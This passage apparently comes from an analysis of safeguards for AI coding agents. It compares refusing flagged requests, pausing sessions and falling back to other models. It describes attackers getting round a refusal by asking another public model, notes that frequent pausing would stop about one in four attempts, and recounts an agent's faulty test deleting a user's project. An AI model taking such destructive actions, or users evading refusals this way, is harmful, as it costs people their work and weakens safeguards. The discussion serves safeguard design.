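Refusing protects less against misuse than the table suggests. Anthropic sells Opus 4.8 to the public. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can therefore ask Opus 4.8 in a new session. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 with fallback performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so the switch gives the attacker little they could not already get.

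How much pausing disrupts work depends on how often the classifiers flag a session. If they flag 5% of sessions and a developer leaves ten agents to work overnight, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have stopped by morning. Flags can be much more frequent in difficult technical work. On Frontier-Bench, pausing would have stopped about one in four Fable 5 attempts but only one in 25 Opus 5 attempts, so it would be a much more reasonable default for Opus 5.

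A pause prevents an accident only if the user then looks closely at the work, and most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through. Stopping can also cause a loss if the agent has moved a user's project into /tmp to reorganise it, because an ordinary clean-up could delete the project before the user returns.

Anthropic could also send more flagged requests to Opus 5, which would reduce both programming errors and recklessness. But for cybersecurity requests, Opus 5 would help attackers more than Opus 4.8 does, because it is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, though far worse at exploiting them.

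A better compromise for coding agents would be to switch models but block deletions outside the project until the user has seen the notice. The agent could keep writing and testing code overnight, and an attacker would gain nothing. The block would have to act after the shell had filled in each variable. If Claude Code had worked this way in August, Opus 4.8 could still have written the same faulty test, but the deletion would have been blocked until Guillemot had seen the notice.
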